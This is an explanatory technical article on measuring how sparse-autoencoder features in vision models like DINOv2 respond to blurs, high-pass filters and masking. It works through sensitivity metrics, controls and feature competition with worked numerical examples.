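# Image perturbations as a test of what visual features depend on

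## Background: visual features and what it means for one to depend on something

An image perturbation is a change to a picture with a stated type and strength, such as a blur of a certain width or a warp that bends straight lines by a certain amount. Computer vision researchers use perturbations to find out what the features inside a model depend on. A feature (many papers write "concept") is a direction or unit in a model's internal representation that responds to a recurring visual pattern, such as fur, a wheel or a row of windows. Its activation is a number that measures how strongly it responds to a whole image or to one place in it. A researcher runs the model on the original picture and on the altered one, then compares the activations. If a feature's activation drops to zero after a blur, the feature probably depended on some of the fine detail that the blur removed.

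The test is useful because these features form in large numbers during training, without anyone designing or naming them. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extracted 32,000 of them from DINOv2, a vision model trained on unlabelled images, and used blurs and other filters to sort the ones that matter most for estimating distance.

### Patches, tokens and dictionaries

DINOv2 is a vision transformer. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) showed that a transformer, the standard architecture for language, also classifies images very well when it works directly on a sequence of image patches. The model cuts the picture into a grid of equal squares and uses one linear map to convert the pixels of each square into a vector, called the patch's token. A stack of layers then updates the tokens. In each layer, self-attention passes information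 between all the tokens, and a small network then processes each token separately. Each patch still has its own token at the last layer, but that token may contain information from anywhere in the picture.

A few tokens don't correspond to any patch. The class token collects information about the image as a whole, and some models add "registers", extra tokens for global information. The version of DINOv2 that Fel and colleagues studied uses 261 tokens per image: one class token, four registers and 256 patch tokens in a 16 by 16 grid. Each token is a vector of 768 numbers.

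Those numbers are hard to interpret one at a time, since a single unit often responds to several unrelated patterns. The usual working assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, is that the model represents each pattern as a direction in the 768-dimensional space, that there are far more such directions than dimensions, and that only a few of them are active in any one token. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that searches for these directions. It rewrites a token's activation vector **a** as a sum:

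a ≈ zD = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

Here D is the dictionary, a table of n fixed directions d₁ to dₙ, and z is the list of n activations, nearly all of them zero. Only z changes from image to image. Suppose a token over a stretch of railway has an activation of 3.2 for feature 512, 1.1 for feature 9,040 and zero for almost all the others. Its vector is then roughly 3.2 times direction 512 plus 1.1 times direction 9,040. If the 3.2 falls to 0.8 after a blur, the blur has changed something that feature 512 depends on.

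*Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025) uses a common form of the network. Its encoder subtracts a learned offset from the token's vector, multiplies the result by a weight matrix, adds a second offset and sets every negative number to zero, which yields z. The decoder multiplies z by the dictionary and adds the first offset back. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus λ times the sum of the activations, so a larger λ penalises active features more heavily. Fel and colleagues instead fixed the number of active features at eight per token. They also required every dictionary direction to be a weighted average of real token vectors, because ordinary SAEs find different features from one training run to the next. Their reconstruction accounted for more than 88 per cent of the variance in the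 tokens, and tests of the dictionary's features cannot cover the rest.

The hypothesis only partly fits the DINOv2 dictionary. Many directions lie closer together than it predicts, and some pairs, such as those for white shirts and black shirts, point in nearly opposite directions. Two neighbouring features may therefore change together under the same filter, so counting them as independent evidence would be unwise.

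### What the strongest images leave open

Researchers usually name a feature by collecting the images or patches that activate it most and looking for what they share. Suppose the strongest images for a feature all show railway tracks. The feature might respond to the lines converging towards the horizon, the repeated texture of the sleepers, or metal. Almost any photograph taken along a track contains all three, so more such photographs would not show which one the feature depends on. A collection of railway scenes and empty fields includes only two of the eight possible combinations of these properties. A track seen from straight above (sleepers and metal, no convergence) or a plain corridor (convergence, no sleepers or metal) would help to separate the candidates, but such pictures may be missing from the collection or ranked too low for anyone to look at.

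Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, describe the same difficulty using a picture of a bird on a branch. A unit that activates on the picture may be responding to the bird or to the branch. They add that people usually inspect the nine images that activate a unit most strongly, and these may all be of one kind even if the unit also responds to other kinds. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, found a real example in their classifier. The nine image patches that most activated one fifth-layer feature seemed to have little in common. Projecting the activations back to pixels showed that the feature responded to the grass in the background, not the objects in the foreground.

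A feature's top images can refute a guess about what it responds to, but they are much weaker at confirming one. Stevens and colleagues found a DINOv2 feature that fired on the pictures of Brazil they had chosen, but gave up the idea of a "Brazil" feature when its strongest images in ImageNet turned out to be lamps. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, asked people to predict the effect of a change. Each participant saw two copies of a picture, with a square covering a different place in each, and chose the copy they thought activated a given unit more. Guessing would give 50 per cent. People scored 60 per cent without reference images, and only 66 to 67 per cent with photographs that activated the unit strongly. Synthetic images did not lead to significantly better scores, although Olah and colleagues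 (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, had argued that optimising an image to activate a unit separates causes from correlates.

SAE features present a similar problem. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, had an AI model judge which of two new bird photographs would activate a feature more. For features of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, the judge was right 66.3 per cent of the time when it saw the top-activating images, and 73.0 per cent when it also saw images with low activations. The gain makes sense, because comparing images with and without a property gives information that similar positive examples lack. But this comparison does not help separate properties that are present or absent together. Two features in the study fired on almost the same images and regions, but one tracked the presence of a pattern and the other its density.

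The location of an activation can also be misleading, because self-attention moves information between patches. Fel and colleagues found "Elsewhere" features in DINOv2 that fire everywhere except on an object, such as a rabbit, and stop firing when the object is absent. A heat map of such a feature highlights the background, even though the object causes the activation. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, describe a "despair" feature whose most active patch was on a bare floor, although spilled pills elsewhere in the picture caused the activation. They reviewed the first 100 features at each layer of another vision transformer by hand. The share they judged to be displaced in this way was highest at layer 22, at about 14 per cent. The count is subjective and the sample is small, but displaced features were scarce in early layers and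 more common in late ones, as one would expect if attention causes the displacement.

### Dependence as a counterfactual

Saying that a feature depends on converging lines means that its activation would change if the lines in the image no longer converged and everything else stayed the same. That altered image may not exist. Let p be the property in question, r the rest of the image, and z(p, r) the feature's activation. The feature depends on the property if replacing p with some other value p′ gives z(p′, r) ≠ z(p, r). Almost any edit shifts an activation slightly, so in practice the size of the change is what matters.

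Under this definition, a feature can depend on more than one thing. The "despair" feature fired only when the spilled pills appeared together with a frowning face, so it depended on both, and removing either would stop it from firing. But if converging lines or sleepers are each enough to make a feature fire, removing one of them may change nothing, even though the feature uses both. Dependence in this sense also differs from a feature's effects later in the model, which Stevens and colleagues measure by suppressing the feature directly and watching the model's predictions. Perturbing the image instead measures what causes the feature to fire.

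It is difficult to change p without also changing r, because images have no separate controls for lines, texture and material. A blur strong enough to erase the sleepers also softens the rails, whose edges form the converging lines, and dulls the small highlights that make steel look like steel. A grey square over the rails removes everything beneath it and adds four edges. Goodfellow, Le and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*, had this problem when they filmed natural scenes to test how well features tolerate rotation. They turned the camera by hand, which introduced small amounts of other movement, and their rotation results agreed less well with a test on computer-generated stripes than their results for sideways movement did. An experimenter can control the stripes exactly, but can vary only their position, orientation and frequency, and a railway feature may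 not respond to them at all.

A filter is therefore an approximation to the counterfactual, good to the extent that one knows what else it alters.

### Spatial frequency

Many filters have a compact description in terms of spatial frequency, the rate at which brightness varies across an image. The simplest case is the pattern of soft light and dark stripes, or grating, that Goodfellow and colleagues used:

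I(x, y) = b + a sin(ω(x cos θ + y sin θ − φ))

The brightness I at position (x, y) varies around an average b, with contrast a. The angle θ sets the orientation of the stripes, and φ shifts them sideways. The spatial frequency is ω. If x and y are in pixels, ω/2π is the number of cycles per pixel, where one cycle is a light stripe and a dark stripe.

If the pattern repeats every 8 pixels, its frequency is 1/8, or 0.125 cycles per pixel. The finest possible stripes, one pixel light and one dark, have a frequency of 0.5 cycles per pixel. Across an image 224 pixels wide, the 8-pixel pattern has a frequency of 28 cycles per image. If the image is enlarged to twice the width, each cycle covers 16 pixels and the frequency falls to 0.0625 cycles per pixel, but the image still contains 28 cycles. A blur with a fixed width in pixels therefore removes different details from a small and a large copy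 of the same photograph.

Any digital image is a sum of gratings with different frequencies, orientations and contrasts, which the Fourier transform computes. Low frequencies carry broad shading, such as a sky that brightens towards the horizon, while high frequencies carry fine detail such as gravel, hair and sharp edges. Blurring is a form of low-pass filtering, which keeps the low frequencies, and high-pass filtering keeps the high ones. The properties people have words for, such as texture, do not separate cleanly into low and high frequencies. In a photograph taken along a railway, the sleepers might be 40 pixels apart near the camera and 4 pixels apart in the distance, so their regular texture would range from 0.025 to 0.25 cycles per pixel. A moderate blur would erase this texture at the far end of the track but leave it visible at the near end.

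Most of the energy in natural images, meaning the squared contrast of their gratings, is at low frequencies, because large surfaces and gradual changes of light dominate most scenes. Fine detail contributes little to the total, even where it is what a viewer notices. Two filters that remove equally wide bands of frequency can therefore remove very different amounts of energy. A blur may change the pixel values little on average and still remove all the detail a texture feature depends on. Field (1987), in *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties of cortical cells*, argued that the efficiency of an image code has meaning only relative to the images it is likely to encode. The strength of a filter likewise depends on the photographs as much as on the filter's settings.

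### Earlier measurements of invariance

The practice of varying a stimulus and recording one unit comes from neuroscience. Nguyen and colleagues recount that in the 1950s Hubel and Wiesel showed images to a cat and found a cell in its visual cortex that fired for edges at a certain orientation. Goodfellow and colleagues devised a score for artificial units. They set each unit's threshold so that it fired on about one per cent of random inputs, found inputs that drove it close to its maximum, and transformed those inputs slightly. The score was the share of transformed inputs on which the unit still fired, divided by the share of random inputs on which it fired. A unit that still fired on 30 per cent of the transformed inputs scored about 30, and the division kept units that are always on from scoring well. Scores rose modestly with depth in stacked autoencoders and substantially in convolutional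 deep belief networks, which have some tolerance of small shifts built in. Zeiler and Fergus studied whole layers of an image classifier. They shifted, scaled and rotated five images by increasing amounts and measured the distance between the original and altered activation vectors at layers 1 and 7. Small changes had a large effect on the first layer and a much smaller one on the top layer. The classifier's output was stable under shifts and scaling but in general not under rotation. Five images is a small sample, and a distance over a whole layer cannot show which features changed. *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues, 2023) proposed measures of invariance for internal representations that apply to neural networks in general. All this work looked for stability, whereas a test of dependence uses the same kind of measurement to look for change.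 From 2024 researchers trained SAEs on whole-image embeddings from vision models, and soon afterwards on patch tokens, which gave them learned features to test in place of neurons.

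## How the change in a feature's activation is measured

A perturbation test combines a feature's activation on the original picture and its activation on the altered copy into one number that researchers can compare across features. The arithmetic is simple, but it is harder to choose which pictures to use, where in the picture to take the activation, and what to compare the change with.

### From picture to activation

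The researcher first picks a set of features to test, since a dictionary may hold tens of thousands. Fel and colleagues, for example, tested the 100 that mattered most for estimating depth. Each feature then needs pictures on which it activates, because an activation of zero cannot fall. Researchers usually choose the pictures with the highest activations, but these are already near the top of the feature's range, so almost any change lowers the activation. If a feature's activations range from 0 to 5 and every chosen picture scores above 4.5, even a harmless edit such as trimming the border will probably lower the activation. Adding pictures from the middle of the range makes this bias easier to notice.

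Each picture is then filtered at several strengths, and every filtered copy goes through the same model and SAE as the original, with all weights fixed. The filter should be applied after any resizing. If the model shrinks a photograph from 2,240 pixels across to 224, a 4-pixel-wide blur applied beforehand shrinks to 0.4 pixels and removes almost no detail.

The SAE gives a feature a separate activation on every token, so the researcher has to pool these into one value per picture. If a feature has an activation of 4.0 on one patch, 2.0 on three others and zero elsewhere, its maximum is 4.0 and its sum is 10.0. If a filter then reduces the activation on the three weaker patches to zero and leaves the strongest unchanged, the maximum stays the same but the sum falls by 60 per cent. Researchers can use the maximum to test whether the pattern is still present anywhere in the picture, and the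 sum or mean to measure how much of the picture contains it.

Pooling over patches alone can miss a feature. Fel and colleagues found hundreds of features in DINOv2 that fire only on register tokens, and some of these respond to properties of the whole image, such as motion blur or lighting. Blurring an image might well activate such a feature while its average over the patches stayed at zero.

### The relative change

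Let a be the pooled activation on the original picture and a′ the pooled activation on the altered one. The feature's sensitivity to the perturbation is

s = (a − a′) / a

A value of 0 means the activation did not change, and a value of 1 means the feature stopped firing. Dividing by a puts strong and weak features on the same scale, so a fall from 4.0 to 1.0 and a fall from 0.8 to 0.2 both give s = 0.75.

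If the activation rises, s is negative, so a rise from 4.0 to 6.0 gives −0.5. Such a rise can be a real effect, since a blur may strengthen a feature that responds to out-of-focus backgrounds or remove detail that was suppressing the activation. SAE activations are never below zero, so s cannot exceed 1, but it has no lower limit. For example, halving an activation gives 0.5, while doubling it gives −1.

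Small baselines make this worse. If a feature goes from 0.1 to 0.4, s is −3, although a change of 0.3 is small for a feature that often reaches 4 or 5. One such picture can dominate an average. Suppose the activation falls from 4.0 to 1.0 on one photograph and rises from 0.1 to 0.4 on another. The two sensitivities are 0.75 and −3, with a mean of about −1.1, as if the filter had strengthened the feature. Adding up the activations first gives totals of 4.1 before filtering and 1.4 after, so s is 0.66. Researchers can also leave out pictures whose baseline falls below a set minimum. Either rule is reasonable if they choose it before looking at the results.

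### Matched controls and strength curves

A sensitivity of 0.75 alone does not show that the feature depends on the suspected cue, because a different alteration of the same size might have had the same effect. A matched control tests this possibility with a second perturbation of comparable strength that leaves the suspected cue intact or alters a different region.

Suppose a feature that fires on railway tracks depends on the regular stripes of the sleepers. The sleepers lie horizontally across the picture, so a vertical blur would merge them into a grey band, while a horizontal blur would leave most of the stripes intact.

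| Perturbation | Original activation | Altered activation | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up-and-down blur (test) | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Sideways blur (control) | 4.0 | 3.0 | 0.25 |

The excess is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50. Any blur of this width lowers the feature's activation by about a quarter, and erasing the sleepers' stripes lowers it by about a further half of its original value. The control isn't perfect, because a sideways blur softens the rails, which run up the picture. If the feature also depends on the rails, softening them lowers the activation in the control, and the excess understates the effect of the sleepers.

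Subtraction also assumes that the two kinds of damage are additive. If they multiply instead, general blurring leaves 75 per cent of the activation, and the loss of the stripes then cuts this from 3.0 to 1.0, a fall of two thirds. Both sensitivities are therefore worth reporting as well as their difference. When the control is already very destructive, with a sensitivity of 0.9, for example, the excess cannot exceed 0.1 however much the cue matters, so the experiment needs a weaker filter.

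"Comparable strength" can mean an equal filter width, an equal area or an equal change in pixel values, and two perturbations can match on one of these but differ on another. If the same filter blurs a square of clear sky and an equal square of gravel, the sky changes much less because it has almost no fine detail to lose. The average squared change in pixel values would show this difference. For local perturbations, several control regions per picture are better than one, because a single random region may cover something the feature depends on.

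Strength adds another dimension. Consider two features tested with blurs of increasing width:

| Blur width (pixels) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of feature A | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Sensitivity of feature B | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

At a blur width of 4 pixels, features A and B look identical. Their full curves suggest that A uses very fine detail, which even a slight blur removes, while B uses a coarser pattern that survives until the blur approaches the pattern's scale. A control curve on the same axis would show which blur strengths do more than general damage.

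The measured change does not always grow with the strength of the perturbation. In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) cut two overlapping crops from the same picture, one shifted diagonally against the other, and measured how far the attention moved within the overlap. They used CLIP, whose image encoder is a vision transformer trained to match pictures with text. The supplement reports that as the shift increased from one to six patches, the distance for ordinary patches grew steadily from 1.49 to 1.96 patch widths. For "outlier" tokens, a small group of patch tokens with unusually large vectors, it rose from 5.18 to 6.88 at a shift of four patches, then fell to 5.53 at six. Ro and colleagues suggest that the drop may come from the overlap, which shrinks as the shift grows. A stronger perturbation can therefore also change the conditions of the measurement.

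### Competition between features

An SAE keeps only a few features active per token, and the way it selects them can distort a sensitivity. The clearest case is the TopK SAE, which computes a value for every feature, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. Suppose k is 2 and three features have values above zero on one token. A blur leaves two of the values unchanged but raises the third, which belongs to a feature for out-of-focus backgrounds. If that rise moves the third feature into the top two, one of the others is set to zero, so its activation falls even though the blur did not change its computed value.

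| Feature | Before selection, original | Before selection, blurred | After selection, original | After selection, blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Converging lines | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Horizon | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Out of focus | 2.0 | 2.8 | 0 | 2.8 |

After selection, the horizon feature falls from 2.5 to zero, so its sensitivity is 1, the highest possible. Its sensitivity before selection is 0, because the blur did not change its value there. It fell to zero only because the out-of-focus feature overtook it and was selected instead. A feature can also become active only because a stronger one has dropped out. Recording values before selection as well as after it reveals both cases.

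The DINOv2 dictionary comes from a variant called BatchTopK, which Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) designed in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* so that complex inputs could activate more features than simple ones. During training, BatchTopK pools the values from a batch of n inputs and keeps the n × k largest. The limit therefore applies to the average across inputs, and the DINOv2 dictionary's eight active features per token are best understood as an average. In one of the paper's language-model SAEs, some inputs activated a single feature and others more than 80. Features also compete more widely during training than in a TopK SAE, because a feature on one token can be displaced by a feature on a token from another picture.

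BatchTopK works differently once training is over. Bussmann and colleagues replace the ranking with a fixed threshold θ, which they estimate by taking the smallest positive activation that survives in each batch and averaging over many batches:

θ = E[min{zᵢⱼ : zᵢⱼ > 0}]

Here zᵢⱼ is the activation of feature j on input i. A value below θ becomes zero and a value above it stays the same, regardless of the other features' activations. In the example above, with θ at 1.0, the horizon feature would keep its activation of 2.5. The documentation for the Kempner Institute's open-source SAE library, *Batch TopK SAE*, describes the same switch, with the library ignoring k and using a running threshold in evaluation mode. A researcher who forgets to switch to evaluation mode would get sensitivities that depend on which other pictures were in the batch.

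The threshold stops features from competing with each other, but a small drop in a feature's value can still set its output to zero. If θ is 1.0 and a feature's value falls from 1.1 to 0.9, its output falls from 1.1 to zero. Its sensitivity s is 1 after the threshold and 0.18 before it. The library's encoding function returns the values from both stages, so recording both takes no extra computation. But the value before the threshold can be negative, in which case s may exceed 1. It can also change when a neighbouring feature changes, because the directions in a dictionary overlap. If two directions of unit length have a dot product of 0.3 and the encoder projects the token onto each of them, adding 2.0 of one direction raises the value for the other by 0.6.

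Some studies record only which features are active. Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes (2026), in *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models*, studied classifiers that base their decisions on a layer of named concepts. They applied 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur and weather effects, to small photographs, and divided the number of concepts active both before and after the corruption by the number active before or after. If eight concepts are active each time and six are the same, the score is 6/10, or 0.6. For a standard model the score fell as low as 0.3 under noise. The measure is useful for judging whether an explanation as a whole stays the same, but it is too coarse to show how much a single feature depends on what was changed. If a feature counted as active above a threshold of 1.0, a fall in its activation from 4.0 to 1.1 would count as no change, while a fall from 1.1 to 0.9 would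 count as a complete loss.

### Where to read the activation

For a local perturbation, the natural procedure is to blur the patch where the feature fires most and read the activation at that same patch. This assumes that the cause of the activation is in that patch, which is false for the "Elsewhere" features in DINOv2. Fel and colleagues found these features among the three most important for several ImageNet classes, including rabbits, foxes and cats. If such a feature fires on a patch of grass in a picture of a rabbit, blurring that patch might barely change the activation, while blurring a random control region that lands on the rabbit could change it much more. A researcher might then conclude that the feature depends on nothing in particular.

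To find the real cause, Fel and colleagues used a random-masking test called RISE. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, devised it to explain the output of an image classifier without access to its internals. The test hides random parts of the picture thousands of times, records the output each time, and gives each pixel the average output over the trials in which that pixel was visible. Fel and colleagues treated DINOv2 and the SAE together as a single function f whose output is the feature's activation. For a picture x and a random mask m, the score of position i is

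Γᵢ = E[f(x ⊙ m) | mᵢ = 1]

The symbol ⊙ means that each pixel is multiplied by its value in the mask, where 1 keeps the pixel and 0 turns it black. The exact average would need every possible mask, so in practice one draws N masks and uses the estimate

Γᵢ ≈ (1 / (N · E[mᵢ])) × Σₙ f(x ⊙ mₙ) · mₙ,ᵢ

To make each mask, Petsiuk and colleagues draw a coarse grid of zeros and ones, enlarge it smoothly to the size of the picture and shift it by a random amount. They do this instead of switching pixels on and off independently because scattered changes to single pixels can have erratic effects on a network, and there are far too many combinations to sample. The enlarged masks have soft edges with values between 0 and 1. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that, apart from these soft edges, the estimate is the mean output when a given pixel is included.

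Suppose a picture is divided into a rabbit and some grass, and each is hidden with a probability of one half. An Elsewhere feature has an activation of 4.0 when both are visible, 2.0 with the rabbit alone, and zero without the rabbit. The rabbit's RISE score is then (4.0 + 2.0)/2 = 3.0, and the grass's is (4.0 + 0)/2 = 2.0. A third region with no effect would score 1.5, the average over all four combinations. A RISE score is therefore an average level, whereas s measures a loss, and only the differences between regions are informative. The rabbit scores well above 1.5 and the grass a little above it, even though the feature fires on the grass.

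Fel and colleagues used 8,000 forward passes for each explanation and consistently found that the animal or object itself was the most important region. Because this result comes from changing the picture, it is good evidence that the features depend on the object. The method takes far more computation than filtering, which requires 21 passes to test one picture with five filters at four strengths, including one pass for the original. However, researchers can use the same masked copies for every feature in the dictionary, which helps when several features share a picture. RISE locates the part of the picture that matters, but a high score for the rabbit does not show whether the feature depends on its fur, outline or ears. Filtering the whole picture can help with that, if the researcher pools the activation over all patches so that a displaced feature still counts.

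A check based on gradients takes less compute. Han and colleagues traced each activation back through CLIP to estimate how much every patch contributed to it, then tested the estimate by starting from a blank picture and putting the patches back in order of contribution. The activation recovered considerably faster than when they put back the patches where the feature fired most strongly. Even features that fire in the right place showed a modest gain. A local test could therefore start by finding the patches that drive the feature, then perturb those patches and read the activation wherever it occurs.

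Some activations also shift location when the picture barely changes. Ro and colleagues measure this for each feature with a Contextual Dependency Score (CDS). They take the five pictures that activate the feature most and cut two crops from each, offset by one patch across and one patch down. The patches in the overlap have identical pixels in both crops, but their position in the grid differs, and so do the patches at the border. They scale each of the feature's two activation maps over the overlap to a sum of 1 and compute the earth mover's distance between them, which is the least total movement that turns one map into the other. The CDS is the average distance over the five pictures, divided by the diagonal of the overlap.

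Because of the scaling, CDS and sensitivity measure separate things. If every activation in the picture halves, s is 0.5 and the distance is zero. If the activation keeps its strength but moves to the far corner, a pooled s is zero and the distance is close to its maximum. Most features in three CLIP models had a low CDS, and between 15 and 32 per cent had a high one. These shares are approximate because Ro and colleagues set the boundary separately for each model, from the shape of its histogram. The supplement reports a similar split for DINOv2. A feature with a high CDS is poorly suited to measurement at a fixed patch, because a shift of one patch is enough to move its activation. A fall at that patch after a blur may therefore only mean that the activation has moved.

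### A small example: blurring parts of aircraft

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) combines most of these steps in a study of local blurring. ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network, was trained to sort photographs into 70 aircraft families and reached 92.2 per cent accuracy on the test set. Its last stage represents each picture as a 7 by 7 grid of vectors, which an SAE with 8,192 features decomposed. The SAE used a penalty on activations instead of a top-k rule, so features did not compete for a limited number of active slots.

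Sharma ranked the features by their mean activation on their 50 strongest patches, looked through the top 100 and chose eight by hand that seemed to match different things, such as landing gear, cabin windows and the struts between a biplane's wings. For each feature's 50 strongest patches he blurred either the target patch or the 3×3 block around it. As controls he blurred a random patch in the same picture and the 3×3 block around that one. He read the activation at the target position every time. He also measured the classifier's logit for the correct class, which is its raw score before conversion to a probability. In a separate test he left the picture alone and set the feature itself to zero, either at its strongest position or at all 49. The averages over the eight features were:

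| Intervention | Fall in activation | Fall in true-class logit |
|---|---|---|
| Blur the target patch | 0.310 | 0.478 |
| Blur a random patch | 0.033 | 0.080 |
| Blur the 3×3 target region | 1.578 | 4.503 |
| Blur a random 3×3 region | 0.286 | 1.074 |
| Delete the feature at its strongest position | (set to zero) | 0.007 |
| Delete the feature everywhere | (set to zero) | 0.098 |

Blurring the 3×3 target region lowered the activation about five and a half times as much as blurring a random region, and all eight features showed a clear gap. This is reasonable evidence that these features depend on detail near where they fire. The results for single patches are weaker. For the feature that fires on the windows of business jets, blurring the target patch lowered the activation by 0.132, while blurring a random patch lowered it by 0.070. Sharma attributes the stronger effect of the larger blur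 to the evidence extending beyond one patch. Another factor may be that, as Petsiuk and colleagues noticed, blurring a small region often has little effect on a good classifier, because it can infer the missing detail from the surroundings and the coarse shading that remains.

Sharma reports absolute falls in activation and gives the original activations only after rescaling them to a range from 0 to 1, so readers cannot compute s from the published tables. Activation fell by 2.288 for the airliner-window feature and by 1.220 for the biplane-strut feature, but the window feature had the highest activations of the eight, so its relative loss may have been no larger. The controls match the tests in blur and roughly in size, but not in content, since a random block may contain mostly sky or runway. The block can also overlap the target region if the random patch lies nearby. The study covers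 only eight hand-picked features, so it cannot show how the rest of the dictionary would behave.

The logit fell by 4.503 after the 3×3 blur and by only 0.098 when Sharma deleted the feature everywhere. The blur removes detail from up to nine of the 49 grid positions and changes every feature that uses this detail, so its effect on the logit shows how much the prediction relies on that part of the picture. Deletion measures how much the prediction relies on this one feature when the picture and the other 8,191 features stay the same. If three features respond to the same row of windows, deleting one may barely matter, although blurring the windows would weaken all three. The blur changed the predicted class in 22 per cent of cases, compared with 4.5 per cent for the random region, and the deletions never changed it.

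Neither logit figure measures what makes the feature fire. Only the fall in its activation, set against the control, bears on that.

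## Blurring and high-pass filtering: fine detail against broad shading

Sharma's local blurs tested whether a feature depends on detail near where it fires. Blurring the whole photograph by increasing amounts tests how fine that detail is, while high-pass filtering keeps the detail and removes the broad shading. Both filters have short formulas, so a researcher can calculate beforehand which patterns each will erase.

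### What a Gaussian blur removes

A Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. A pixel at distance d has a weight proportional to exp(−d²/2σ²), where σ is the width of the blur in pixels.

Since an image is a sum of gratings, it is enough to work out what the blur does to one of them. The averaging leaves the stripes where they were and multiplies their contrast by the average of cos(2πfu), where f is the frequency in cycles per pixel and u is a random offset drawn from the Gaussian. This average is the blur's frequency response:

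H(f) = exp(−2π²σ²f²)

At zero frequency H is 1, so the mean brightness does not change. As the stripes become finer, H falls smoothly towards zero. There is no sharp boundary between what the blur keeps and what it removes, so researchers usually quote the frequency at which half the contrast remains. Setting H(f) to ½ gives 2π²σ²f² = ln 2, and therefore

f½ = √(ln 2 / 2) / (πσ) ≈ 0.187/σ

With σ = 2, the half-amplitude frequency is about 0.094 cycles per pixel, or one cycle every 10.7 pixels. That is 21 cycles across an image 224 pixels wide. Energy scales with the square of contrast, so a quarter of the energy remains at this frequency.

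DINOv2's patches are 14 pixels wide, slightly more than this period. The formula shows how much contrast stripes of different widths keep after a blur with σ = 2:

| Cycles per patch | Period (pixels) | Contrast remaining |
|---|---|---|
| ½ | 28 | 90% |
| 1 | 14 | 67% |
| 2 | 7 | 20% |
| 4 | 3.5 | 0.2% |

This blur mainly removes detail inside patches and preserves most of the layout across them. In the railway photograph, the near sleepers (40 pixels apart) would keep 95 per cent of their contrast and the distant ones (4 pixels apart) less than 1 per cent. A feature that stops firing at this setting probably depends on something smaller than a patch, perhaps a texture or the sharpness of an edge.

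### What high-pass filtering keeps

The simplest high-pass filter subtracts the blurred copy from the original:

I_high = I − (G_σ ∗ I) + m

Here G_σ ∗ I is the image after a Gaussian blur of width σ, and m is the mean brightness of the original. The high-pass filter's response at every frequency f above zero is 1 − exp(−2π²σ²f²), so for a given σ the filter and the blur each pass half the contrast at the same frequency. Subtraction alone leaves an image with an average of zero and many negative pixel values, so one usually adds m back. One then has to clip any values still outside 0 to 255.

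A single row of pixels shows the effect. Suppose the row is 224 pixels long and its brightness starts at 50 and rises by half a grey level per pixel, as a wall might brighten towards a window. Halfway along, between pixels 111 and 112, the brightness also jumps by 60. With σ = 2 and a mean of 136, the values are:

| | Far left (pixel 50) | Just before the step | Just after the step | Far right (pixel 174) |
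|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75 | 106 | 166 | 197 |
| Blurred | 75 | 130 | 142 | 197 |
| High-pass | 136 | 112 | 160 | 136 |

The blur leaves the slow ramp unchanged, because averaging equally on both sides of a point on a straight slope gives that point's own value. It turns the step into a gradual rise about 8 pixels long. The high-pass filter flattens the ramp completely and reduces the step to a dark line next to a bright one. Far from the step, the two sides, which had brightnesses of 75 and 197, become the same grey.

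Berman, Golomb and Walther (2017), in *Scene content is predominantly conveyed by high spatial frequencies*, warn that subtracting a blurred copy of an image causes ripples and spurious negative values. They recommend multiplying the image's Fourier amplitudes by a smoothly tapered filter instead. For an exact Gaussian, the two procedures are equivalent except at the image's borders. Any filter that removes the mean also produces negative values. The warning matters more for other kinds of blur, such as a plain average over a square.

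Fel and colleagues tested DINOv2's depth features on high-pass filtered images, using the filter to emphasise projective geometry such as converging lines. In an image of a railway track, the filter keeps the edges of the rails, but it also keeps the gravel, the grain of the sleepers, the lettering on a sign and the outline of any shadow with a crisp border. It removes gradual changes in brightness, such as soft shading on a curved surface. A feature that still fires on the filtered image does not need those gradients, but it could just as easily be responding to texture as to perspective. Their description of the manipulations gives no blur width or cutoff, so readers cannot calculate which scales of detail the filters removed.

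### Equal settings, unequal changes

Blurring and high-pass filtering with the same σ do not change an image by the same amount, so a larger drop in a feature's response under one filter does not by itself show that the feature depends more on what that filter removed. In a typical photograph, energy falls roughly with the square of frequency, so each octave (each doubling of frequency) holds about the same amount. In an image 224 pixels wide, the narrow range from 1 to 11 cycles per image holds about as much energy as the range from 11 to 112.

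The size of a change can be measured as the average squared difference between the original and filtered pixels, divided by the image's total energy excluding the mean. At each frequency, a blur contributes (1 − H)² of the energy there, and a high-pass filter contributes H². For an idealised image with equal energy in every octave from 1 to 112 cycles, the totals are:

| σ (pixels) | Half-amplitude frequency (cycles per image) | Change from blur | Change from high-pass filter |
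|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 16% | 70% |
| 2 | 21 | 30% | 55% |
| 4 | 10.5 | 45% | 40% |

At σ = 1 the high-pass filter changes the image more than four times as much as the blur. A feature with a sensitivity of 0.3 to the blur and 0.8 to the high-pass filter might then be reacting only to the difference in strength. To match a blur of σ = 2 on this image, the high-pass filter would need a σ of about 6.5, which lowers its half-amplitude frequency from 21 to 6.5 cycles per image. Real photographs differ from the ideal, so the match has to be calculated for each one.

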